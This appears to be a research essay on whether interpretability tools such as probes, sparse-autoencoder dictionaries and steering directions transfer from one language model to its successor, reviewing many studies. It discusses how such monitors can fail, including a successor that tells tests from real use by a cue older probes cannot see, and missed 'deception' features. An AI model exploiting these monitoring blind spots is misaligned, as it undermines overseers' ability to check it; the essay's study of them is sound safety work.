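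*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used probes to find when a model settles on its answer. The researchers shuffled the option letters but kept the options in order. A probe placed just after the last option could still identify the position of the winning option but no longer its letter, which became readable only near the point where the model answers. Both models tested, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, therefore seem to choose an option first and find its letter afterwards, in line with the account of Chinchilla. But the Qwen model represented each label by a mix of its place in the list and its place in the alphabet, while the Llama model relied more on list order.

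One of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied has only 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than the larger of the two Chinchilla models that failed, so the ability doesn't require a very large model. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected this, and suggested that the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that every model they tested could name the right colour when asked directly, even those that failed when they had to give a letter. The weaker models apparently lacked the link between an answer and its label. The ability therefore looks more like a recombination of existing parts than something built from nothing. To confirm this, someone would have to search a model that fails for the parts of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues traced the circuit only in the largest of the three Chinchilla models, and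 compared the three by their scores.

Some mechanisms also recur across different developers' models on harder tasks. *A Implies B* (2024) describes a circuit for simple logical deduction in Mistral-7B, with four kinds of attention heads that find the relevant rule, move it, process the facts and select the answer. Gemma-2-9B has heads with similar attention patterns. The comparison is preliminary, and it has the same selection effect because the two models are similar in size and both solve the problem.

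### Which mechanisms should be expected to recur?

Trott offers two criteria for identifying mechanisms that are likely to generalise. First, the mechanism should operate on sequences of tokens in a way that plainly helps predict the next one, instead of matching a concept that people defined beforehand. Second, it should have potential for more abstract uses. Induction heads meet both criteria, since repeated sequences are common in text and a head that matches exact repetitions might also come to match words of the same type.

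Most of the John and Mary circuit also does well on the first criterion, because noticing a repeated word and copying another one are useful in almost any text. Matching an answer to a letter is useful only in text with lettered lists, and for that task the models shared the broad algorithm but handled the labels differently. Many of the abilities that worry people in new models, such as deception, are concepts that people defined beforehand. Trott's criteria give little reason to expect that a mechanism found for deception in one model will reappear in the next.

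However, larger models might be more alike. In Trott's experiment, attention heads that attend to the previous token developed more similarly in two models when both were larger. This fits a broader hypothesis that large models trained on a lot of data converge on similar representations. But all the models in the experiment were small, so it provides only weak evidence about whether the trend continues in commercial models.

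Components may recur more widely than the circuits that contain them. In the Pythia models, induction heads contribute to both the John and Mary task and the years task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a comparison of three models with about a billion weights each, concludes that every frontier model would need its own circuit analysis. It also suggests that the different circuits in models of the same class may share a common base, such as heads that attend to the preceding token. If that holds for new abilities too, researchers could start with the familiar heads in a successor and trace which unfamiliar components use their output.

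## Do dictionaries, probes and steering directions work on a model they were not built for?

An algorithm can recur in a new model even when different attention heads perform it. Dictionaries, probes and steering directions transfer less easily, because each is defined in one model's activation space, as the thought experiment with the matrix *M* showed. But anyone who knew *M* could convert an old probe into one that works on the new model, and researchers can estimate something like *M* by running both models on the same text.

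### How to move a tool

Suppose researchers want to move a steering direction from a predecessor to its successor. They run both models on several thousand prompts and record the activity at the last token of each one. Every prompt then gives a pair of vectors, *x* from the predecessor and *y* from the successor. The researchers look for the matrix *A* and the constant *b* that make

*y* ≈ *Ax* + *b*

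as accurate as possible on average. This requires no labels, only the knowledge that both models read the same prompt. The two vectors can also differ in length.

A direction is a difference between two points, so *b* cancels out, and a direction *d* in the predecessor becomes *Ad* in the successor. If *d* was the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, *Ad* estimates the same difference in the successor. For a dictionary or a probe, it can be easier to fit a map from the successor's space to the predecessor's and apply the old tool there unchanged, with its old labels.

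Early studies looked for matching latents in separately trained dictionaries, without using a map between the models. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Pythia model with Mamba, a language model that works without attention. It paired each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The average best correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random starting weights, and only 0.81 between two dictionaries for the same model. Most of the mismatch therefore came from training the dictionaries rather than from the change of model. Simple latents, such as those for a single word, matched better than latents for more complex themes.

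Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents in a similar way and found that they had similar geometric arrangements in different models. But they first discarded pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword. Their result therefore describes only latents that have a counterpart, and would not cover a successor's new features.

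Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Dictionaries moved from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to a 9-billion-weight one left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the smaller model's activity has 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's has 3,584, so a moved dictionary misses at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger space.

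Those extra dimensions might contain what is new in the larger model. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2 latents into structural ones, such as a latent for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, which depend on what a sentence is about. Structural latents mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their additional dimensions mainly for increasingly specific concepts. That would fit the argument about successors, but it is a conjecture, because the experiment tested how the small model's latents transferred to the large model and did not examine what else the large model contained.

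The moved dictionaries were still useful as a starting point. In a pair of Pythia models, training the larger model's dictionary from the moved one took 30% to 50% less computing power than training it from scratch. This resembles the test with two teams, one of which already understands the predecessor. The team with the old dictionary would reconstruct the successor's activity sooner, but it would still have to explain that activity.

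### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models at once instead of moving it from one model to another. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four models with about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. All four models share one list of latents, but each has its own encoder, which turns its activity into strengths for the latents, and its own decoder, which turns those strengths back into activity.

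During training, all four models receive the same text and must use the same set of latents for it. Half the time the set depends on all four models jointly, and half the time on one randomly selected model. Training also rewards latent strengths from one model that can reconstruct another model's activity. Both methods push each latent towards the same meaning in every model. When each model used the finished dictionary alone, variance explained averaged 0.803, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 average for dictionaries dedicated to one model.

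The team then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and attached it later, the frozen dictionary explained 0.97 to 0.98 times as much variance as the model's own dictionary did. This ratio was 0.97 for a Qwen model with a partly different design, and about 1.01 for both a Llama model that its developer had further trained as an assistant and a model from Tencent.

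The team found little sign that a new decoder reuses old latents for unrelated things, which would make their labels wrong. The latents' activity in an attached model correlated with their activity in the original models as strongly as if the attached model had been included from the start. Six latents with well-checked meanings responded to the same kinds of text in the attached models as in the originals.

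These results show a frozen dictionary explaining a new model as well as one built for it, but they are limited evidence that successors contain little that is new. All these models are of similar size, and none can do much that the others can't. The score is also an average over tokens, which gives rare tokens little weight, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a new model has a feature that is active on one token in 100,000, and that missing it loses half of the variance on that token. The average would fall by 0.000005, whereas repeating the training of the shared dictionary changes it by up to 0.003. The dictionary could therefore miss a rare but dangerous feature without any visible effect on the score.

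Only 10.6% of the shared dictionary's labels were clear under an automatic test, compared with 4.1% to 10.2% for the dedicated dictionaries. Sharing therefore did not make the labels worse, and the problem lies with dictionaries or labelling methods in general.

Agreement was weaker on what the latents do. Ognev and colleagues scored each latent on how well it tracks patterns in a model's input and on how it affects the output. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. A label describing which texts activate a latent is therefore safer to reuse than a claim about how the latent affects the output.

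*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) describes a more general shared space that can hold probes and dictionaries and can also pass activity to tools made for a particular model. The researchers trained nine probes on four models, for properties such as toxicity and sentiment, and applied them unchanged to a fifth model added later. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.966 on the original four models and 0.959 on the fifth. The bias probe fell more, from at least 0.956 to 0.853.

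Kim and colleagues had screened their models first. They fitted a simple map from each model to a reference model and checked how often it could pick out the right text from 4,096 candidates. Every model scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they kept only the high scorers for the main study. This screening takes little compute, and a developer could repeat it on a successor. But the good results apply to models that pass, and a developer who needs to check a particular successor cannot swap it for a more compatible one.

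### The map works where it has data

In the largest test of moving directions between models, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*) transferred tools from each of 11 models to the other ten, giving 110 pairs. The models came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion weights. One tool was a steering direction that makes a model refuse harmless requests. Another was a direction that scores possible answers to a question by how likely they are to be correct, tested on the question sets ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

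They measured recovery, the share of the effect of the target model's own tool that the moved tool reproduced:

*R* = (*E*_moved − *E*₀) / (*E*_own − *E*₀)

Here *E*₀ is the result without any tool. If a model refuses no harmless requests normally, 80% with its own direction and 40% with the moved one, recovery is 50%. The result depended heavily on the text used to fit the map:

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness (ARC-Challenge) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) |
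|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |

A negative figure means the moved tool did worse than no tool. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the effect depends on which direction is used. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, with no labels from the target model, raised average recovery from 54% to 102%. Model size hardly mattered once the map had those prompts. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights had 101% of the native effect on one with 70 billion.

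The map needs to be fitted on prompts in the right format as well as on the right topic. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the correctness effect on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The tool takes a question followed by a possible answer as input, but the map was fitted only on questions.

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a coverage score, *c*. It measures how much of a tool lies along directions in which the source model's activity varied on the text used to fit the map. Imagine that this activity had only two dimensions and varied only horizontally. The map could learn nothing about the vertical dimension. A tool pointing diagonally, at 45 degrees, would keep its horizontal part and lose its vertical part, giving a *c* of about 0.71. If the two models' activity is related by a linear map on the text in question, then

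sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²)

where θ is the angle between the moved direction and the target's own direction, and κ is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the pair of models. When *c* reaches 1, the angle is zero. In the experiments, refusal directions with *c* of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

The team also tested whether maps could predict activity on an unfamiliar kind of text. A map fitted on all nine domains explained 0.47 of the variance on new prompts from those domains. A map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth, which is worse than predicting the same average activity for every prompt.

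Moving a tool to another model does not always save work. With the same 32 prompts, researchers could build a refusal direction in the target model itself and recover 97%, because the only labels they needed were which prompts were harmful. Moving the correctness tool was more useful, since on ARC-Challenge it was worth about 25 labelled questions in the target model.

### A region that the predecessor never entered

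If a map fails outside the text used to fit it, it seems likely to fail on a successor's new abilities unless that text includes examples of them. A developer can include such examples because the predecessor can be run on text that it could never have written. Suppose a successor can break into a computer network over hundreds of steps and its predecessor cannot. The developer could still run the predecessor on transcripts of the attack and use them to fit the map, without labelling them. A direction for harmful requests might then work on the successor during an attack.

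The developer would have to know about the ability before anyone could collect the transcripts. Armstrong and colleagues list this as a limitation, since researchers can cover the region where a tool operates only if they know where that region is. When a successor first does something unforeseen, the developer would be relying on a map without relevant data, much like the map that failed on the ninth domain.

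Fitting a map on more text also cannot add a distinction that the predecessor doesn't make. Suppose the successor can distinguish a test from real use by a subtle clue, and the predecessor's activity is the same with or without the clue. Any map from the predecessor's activity then gives the same output in both cases. The predecessor also has no direction for the clue, so the developer has none to transfer to the successor.

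Researchers would not detect this problem from the coverage score, because they calculate it from only the tool and the predecessor's activity. A high score is a reason to expect that an old direction will still work on the successor, but the score would be the same however many new features the successor had.

The experiments covered only shared properties and did not test sparse autoencoder latents or circuits. Recovery compares the effect of a transferred tool with that of the target model's own tool, so the team had to leave out targets whose own tool had little effect. In terms of risk-weighted coverage, the 102% recovery is encouraging for the old part of a successor (c_old). It helps with the new part (c_new) only where the successor uses an old concept in a new situation.

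### Reading a larger model with a smaller model's explainer

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried to move a tool that describes a model's activity in words. The tool has two networks: one reads an activity vector and describes it in English, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have captured much of what was in it.

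Vitenko trained this explainer on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and used fitted maps to apply it to models with 8 billion and 30 billion. On ordinary web and chat text, it explained 63.2% of the variance on the original model, 33.4% on the 8-billion model and 38.6% on the 30-billion model.

A score of about 0.33 does not show that roughly half of what the explainer used to capture has been replaced by something new. When Vitenko translated the activity into the small model's space and back without putting it into words, variance explained was 0.584 and 0.686, so most of the loss occurred when the explainer worked on the translated activity. Even in its own model, the explainer scored only 0.304 on unfamiliar text from mathematical reasoning, so a score this low can arise without any change of model.

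Another of Vitenko's tests, more relevant to the argument, used about 960 points in worked solutions where the small and the large model were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting the solution next. If the explainer picked up what was specific to the large model, its descriptions of the two models should have differed along with this likelihood, but the correlations were weak, between 0.07 and 0.19. The descriptions were mostly about the shared text.

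This result fits the argument, but it also follows partly from the method. Vitenko fitted the map to predict the small model's activity from the large model's, so anything in the large model that doesn't help with that prediction tends to be lost before it reaches the explainer. The explainer could therefore miss something specific to the large model that would be easy to understand with a tool built for that model. Someone could separate these two possibilities by training an explainer on the large model and repeating the test. A developer who relies on the old tool risks getting descriptions that still read fluently but leave out most of what distinguishes the successor.

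A steering direction from the same small model transferred much better. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to question its own work and edited the descriptions to predict that it would continue instead. Averaging the resulting changes in activity gave a direction that makes the model question its work less and write shorter solutions. With the strength tuned for each model, this direction shortened answers to a set of 400 mathematics questions by 30% to 35% in Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion weights. In the models with 8 and 30 billion weights, it shortened answers more than a direction built from those models' own activity.

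The direction also kept its drawbacks, lowering accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size. Its success shows that a tool can work across a more than hundredfold increase in model size when it acts on a habit that all the models have, such as checking their work. It gives little information about habits that appear only in the larger models.

### Probes that need no map

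Researchers can also avoid fitting a map by describing each text through its similarity to other texts. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose 300 to 600 reference texts, called anchors, for each task. They ran each model on the anchors and described any new text by the angles between the model's activity on that text and its activity on each anchor. This could help because all the angles stay the same if *M*, the matrix in the thought experiment, only rotates the space. A probe that reads angles would then need no adjustment.

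A probe trained on one model could then run directly on another. The team chose the most promising source probe without using any labels from the new model. On average, it kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance performance of a probe trained on the new model, depending on the task. The tasks included predicting which answer a model would choose, detecting unsafe replies and predicting whether a solution to a math problem would be correct.

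Several probes failed to transfer, and some of these failures run against the argument about successors because the probes were moved to weak models. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, every probe from another model did little better than guessing on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the least accurate of the models on those questions, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Probes for correct answers on another test, MMLU, also failed when moved to a Llama model with 1 billion weights. But a probe moved from the 1-billion model to a much stronger one with 70 billion weights scored 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model.

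The success with the larger model may be less impressive than it looks, because a probe for the correct option could score well on an accurate model simply by detecting which option the model is about to choose, which is usually the right one. Such a probe would fail on a model that often chooses wrongly. Probes that predict a model's choice did transfer almost perfectly, and Bakker and Louizos found that transfer was better into models that answered more accurately. The latter finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

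The failure most relevant to the argument involved GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Probes trained on other models scored 0.524, about the same as guessing, at predicting from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether its final answer would be correct. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.785, so a simple probe could read the information, but the rule learned from the other models did not apply. Probes for unsafe replies also did worse on GPT-OSS and Gemma-3-12B than on the models in the original group. Some of those scores are unreliable, because fewer than 5% of the newer models' replies on one of the two datasets were unsafe.

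None of this shows that GPT-OSS has a new mechanism for mathematics. Probes for trivia questions transferred to it very well, so its activity is not generally unlike that of other models. Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics test that sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. That design does not prevent all transfer, since the two largest models that Vitenko steered also have it, though they belong to the same family as the source model. Armstrong and colleagues' results for other tools suggest that a map fitted on mathematical solutions might also succeed where the anchors failed.

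The researchers discovered that the probes had failed by comparing their scores with labelled solutions from GPT-OSS. A developer who reused an old probe to avoid that labelling would see ordinary-looking scores and have no direct sign that the scores were close to guesses. Bakker and Louizos leave methods for predicting such failures to future work.

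## Does feature splitting show that new features are refinements of old ones?

Old labels would be more useful if a successor's new features were mostly narrower versions of its predecessor's features. A researcher who found an unfamiliar feature could then look for the broader one it came from and get a rough idea of its meaning. The main reason to expect new features to be refinements is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller dictionary had a single broad latent.

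### One San Francisco latent becomes eleven

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In the smallest dictionary, a single latent represents San Francisco. The middle one has two latents in its place and the largest has eleven. These latents point in similar directions to the original but represent more specific concepts.

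The old label is still true of the eleven narrower latents, since they are all about San Francisco, but it doesn't distinguish between them. How much this matters depends on the subject. Suppose a predecessor's dictionary has a latent for computer security, and the successor's has one for advice about passwords and another for finding unknown flaws in software. The label "computer security" fits both and would help a researcher find them, but only the second is a reason for concern.

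If most new features arise this way, old labels roughly describe the new model. Earlier work would then explain a little about each new feature, so c_new in the formula for risk-weighted coverage would be above zero.

But larger dictionaries also contain latents with no broader version in the smaller ones. In the same region as the San Francisco latents, Templeton and colleagues found earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries and nothing related in the smallest. All three dictionaries describe the same model, so the smallest one lacked latents for something that was already in Claude 3 Sonnet. A researcher who compared such an incomplete dictionary with a better one for a successor would wrongly count the missing features as new.

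### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Small dictionaries mostly lack latents for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

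The size of the dictionary determined how rare a concept could be. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of live latents. A latent counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column below applies this rule to each dictionary:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that are dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco | Rarest concept with an even chance of a latent |
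|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 | about 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the team found latents for only about 60% of them. By the same rule, a dictionary that captures a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as the largest one had.

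A rare, dangerous skill is the kind of thing that a limited dictionary misses. Training lowers the average error over all tokens, so a latent's value depends on how often it is active and how much error it removes when it is. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more latent, which could represent either a city neighbourhood that comes up once in 10 million tokens or a technique for sabotaging a power grid that comes up once in a billion. If each would remove the same amount of error when active, representing the neighbourhood lowers the average a hundred times more, so training favours it regardless of how much harm the technique could do. The dictionary also needs examples to learn from, and the technique would come up only about eight times in eight billion tokens of training text.

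Many dangerous subjects are common enough to have latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security flaws in code, deception and biological weapons. They also distinguish knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. Similarly, a subject can be more common than the skills it involves, since people write about biological weapons fairly often but very rarely write out the specific skills needed to make one.

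A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. A rare skill might likewise appear as an unusual combination of common latents. The dictionary would then reproduce the model's activity fairly well, but a researcher reading its labels one by one would find nothing about the skill.

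Researchers may be able to make up for a concept's rarity by adding examples of it to the dictionary's training text. For instance, they could include many examples of network attacks and get latents for attack skills from a fairly small dictionary. This would work if what matters is how often the concept occurs in the dictionary's text, but it would help less if the model's own training text matters more. The experiment could not separate these effects because the two texts were very similar. Researchers would also have to suspect a skill before they could collect examples of it, as they would when fitting a map between two models.

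### Separating new information from finer labels

The San Francisco and earthquake latents show that a larger dictionary can both refine old features and add new ones, but not how often it does each. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) devised a way to measure this by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same model. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructed the model's activity better, the latent had supplied missing information, and they called it novel. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent only re-expressed information the smaller dictionary already had, which was now represented twice.

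Testing every combination would take too much computing power, so they instead compared each latent's direction with every direction in the smaller dictionary. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as novel if its highest similarity was below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Two dictionaries of the same size had close matches for 94% of their latents, so differences between training runs can explain only a small part of the 43%. Adding the 657 latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the larger dictionary's improvement.

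One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger dictionary's error is 0.29 higher.

So for this pair of dictionaries, finer labels and missing information each accounted for a substantial share of the new features. The exact proportion is less certain because it depends on the threshold, which the team chose after looking at the data and set at 0.4 for a Gemma model. The team also studied only two small models, and all of its dictionaries were much smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

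Some of the re-expressed latents were combinations of old ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary could use nine, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. Training favours the nine because it penalises active latents, even though they add no information.

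The team looked for such combinations in practice by training a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2 Small. This SAE broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Many of the parts resembled latents from a small dictionary. Given a description of a latent's parts, another language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

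This is encouraging because a researcher could partly understand a new latent by looking up the labels of several old ones. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the method missed nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. "Famous German scientist" also describes many people besides Einstein, and for a dangerous skill, the detail missing from the old labels may be the one that matters.

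### When a broad latent goes silent

A larger dictionary can also make an old label inaccurate. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a dictionary for the model Gemma-2-2B that seems to respond to words starting with S but does not respond to "short". Another latent responds to "short" and represents its first letter instead, an effect the paper calls absorption. When the team removed the "starts with S" component from the second latent's direction, switching that latent off no longer had much effect on whether the model named the right letter.

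Absorption happens because "short" always starts with S. If the directions for "short" and "starts with S" are at right angles, two latents can represent the word at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces the same activity at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. A training penalty on total strength therefore favours the single latent, and the "starts with S" latent does not activate for "short".

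Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their count is probably too low, because they left out cases where the broad latent was only weakened or where several narrow latents took over together.

This could mislead someone who reuses a label. Suppose researchers have labelled a latent in a predecessor "deception". They train a larger dictionary for the successor and find a latent that responds to most of the same texts, so they give it the same label. If the larger dictionary also has a narrow latent for a new form of deception, the broad latent may not activate on that form, and the researchers would see no sign of deception when the successor used it.

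One way around this problem is to check a latent against a probe. The simple probe that the team fitted directly to the model's activity correctly classified "short" as starting with S. Another way is to carry the old dictionary over without retraining it. It then can't gain new narrow latents that absorb its old ones, though it may have no good way to represent the new cases.

Absorption also makes it harder to tell refinements from novel latents. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so a researcher who looked for the latent's parent by comparing directions would probably conclude that the two were unrelated.

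### What larger dictionaries still leave unexplained

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily recover everything that a smaller one misses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the reconstruction error of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the model's activity predicted about half of the error, and the rest behaved differently.

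The predictable part of the reconstruction error shrinks as dictionaries grow, so the team thinks it contains the features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionary sizes when the number of active latents was similar. SAEs trained on this part alone reconstructed it less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. When the team replaced the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, the unpredictable part still caused a share of the performance loss proportional to its size.

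Larger dictionaries also tended to do worst on the same tokens as smaller ones, though their errors were smaller overall. A developer who trains a larger dictionary for a successor may therefore still have the poorest explanations for the same kinds of text as before. It is unclear whether the unpredictable part of the error consists of features, so it may be neither a refinement nor a new feature.

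### Following features while the model changes

All this evidence comes from enlarging the dictionary while the model stays the same. Splitting therefore shows how a description becomes finer, which is only indirect evidence about how a model gains features. If a developer trains a larger dictionary for a larger successor, the extra latents could come from the larger dictionary or the larger model. Ognev and colleagues did the reverse by freezing one dictionary and attaching new models to it, but those models were all about equally capable.

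Following a single model through training is a closer test, because the model gains abilities along the way. An early snapshot can stand in for the predecessor and a later one for the successor. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) and several earlier studies use one crosscoder for all the snapshots to track each feature as its direction and strength change. According to *Learning to Read Out*, training a separate dictionary for each snapshot and matching the latents afterwards is error-prone, because dictionaries with different random starting points learn partly different latents.

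Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Twenty of the 32 snapshots come from before step 10,000, so a feature that lasted that long must have been present during the first 7% of training. Most features therefore appeared early, which supports the idea that a successor shares most of its features with its predecessor.

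Features that appeared later tended to be more complex. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and its ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature was strongest. In the larger Pythia model, features that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, and features that depend on wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Someone who analysed the model at step 5,000 would have found the preceding-token features but few of the induction or wider-context features.

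In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of three training snapshots from models with about a billion weights, and measured how much each latent helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. In their Pythia model, latents that already mattered after 1 billion tokens included ones for the word endings "-ans" and "-ists" and for the words "man" and "woman". Those that mattered mainly after 286 billion tokens included detectors for prepositions, for nouns formed from verbs (such as "reactions") and for names made up of several words.

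In these examples the model moved from specific features to more general ones, which is the opposite of splitting. A detector for prepositions, for instance, is not a narrower version of a detector for "-ans". The "harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku developed similarly, when fine-tuning joined many kinds of harm into one concept. Old labels may describe what such a feature is built from, but they don't include the general concept.

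Late features don't always bring a new ability, either. The Pythia model's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, although the latents behind it kept changing. A count of new features in a successor could therefore overstate how much it has learned to do.

Larger models may also form features that smaller ones never do. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) tracks features for categories of concepts across training snapshots and model sizes, and reports clear thresholds in both training time and model size for their appearance. If that holds for commercial models, some of a larger successor's features would have no counterpart in its predecessor at any stage of training.

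Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) give the most direct support for the refinement view in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained separate dictionaries on seven snapshots of two Pythia models and matched features by the tokens that activate them. In each model, they found about 50 features that mostly formed early and then persisted. They could connect 64% of the features active at the end of training in the smaller model, and 53% in the larger one, to this group through chains of features that respond to overlapping sets of tokens.

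If later features grow out of a few early ones, a researcher who understood the early ones would know something about over half of what followed. But the connections are loose. In 99.6% of them, the two features tend to be active in the same contexts, but one's tokens are not simply a subset of the other's. Some of the 50 early features also deal with basics such as word forms, so a connection to one of them may reveal very little about what a later feature means.

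The same study allows a rough estimate of how many features appear late. New features appeared about 40 times faster during the first 1% of training than afterwards, and the rate later fell by roughly another factor of ten. But the remaining 99% of training is so long that, even if the second drop came all at once at step 10,000, about a third of all new features would have appeared after the first 1%. That figure includes features that later disappeared, and some of the apparent new features may be errors in matching the dictionaries.

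A feature's label also seems to last longer than its direction. The tokens that activate the 50 features were largely settled by step 1,000, but the features' directions kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 back into the finished model's dictionary, this did about as much damage as removing the features. Ge and colleagues also found that most directions turned sharply around step 1,000 and rotated more slowly after that. A developer who trains a predecessor further might therefore be able to keep a feature's label but need a new steering direction for it.

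These results apply only to fairly common features in small models. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature only if it was active on at least one token in 200. A feature as rare as the power-grid technique would fall far below that limit throughout training, whether it had grown out of an older feature or was new.

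## When a model gains an ability, does it gain a new mechanism?

Researchers could follow features through the training of small models because the developers had published snapshots. Outsiders mostly have test scores for the newest commercial models, and several of those scores rose steeply in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, and an April revision of the foundation's paper reported a new high of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according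 to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Models also became much better at breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeover, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

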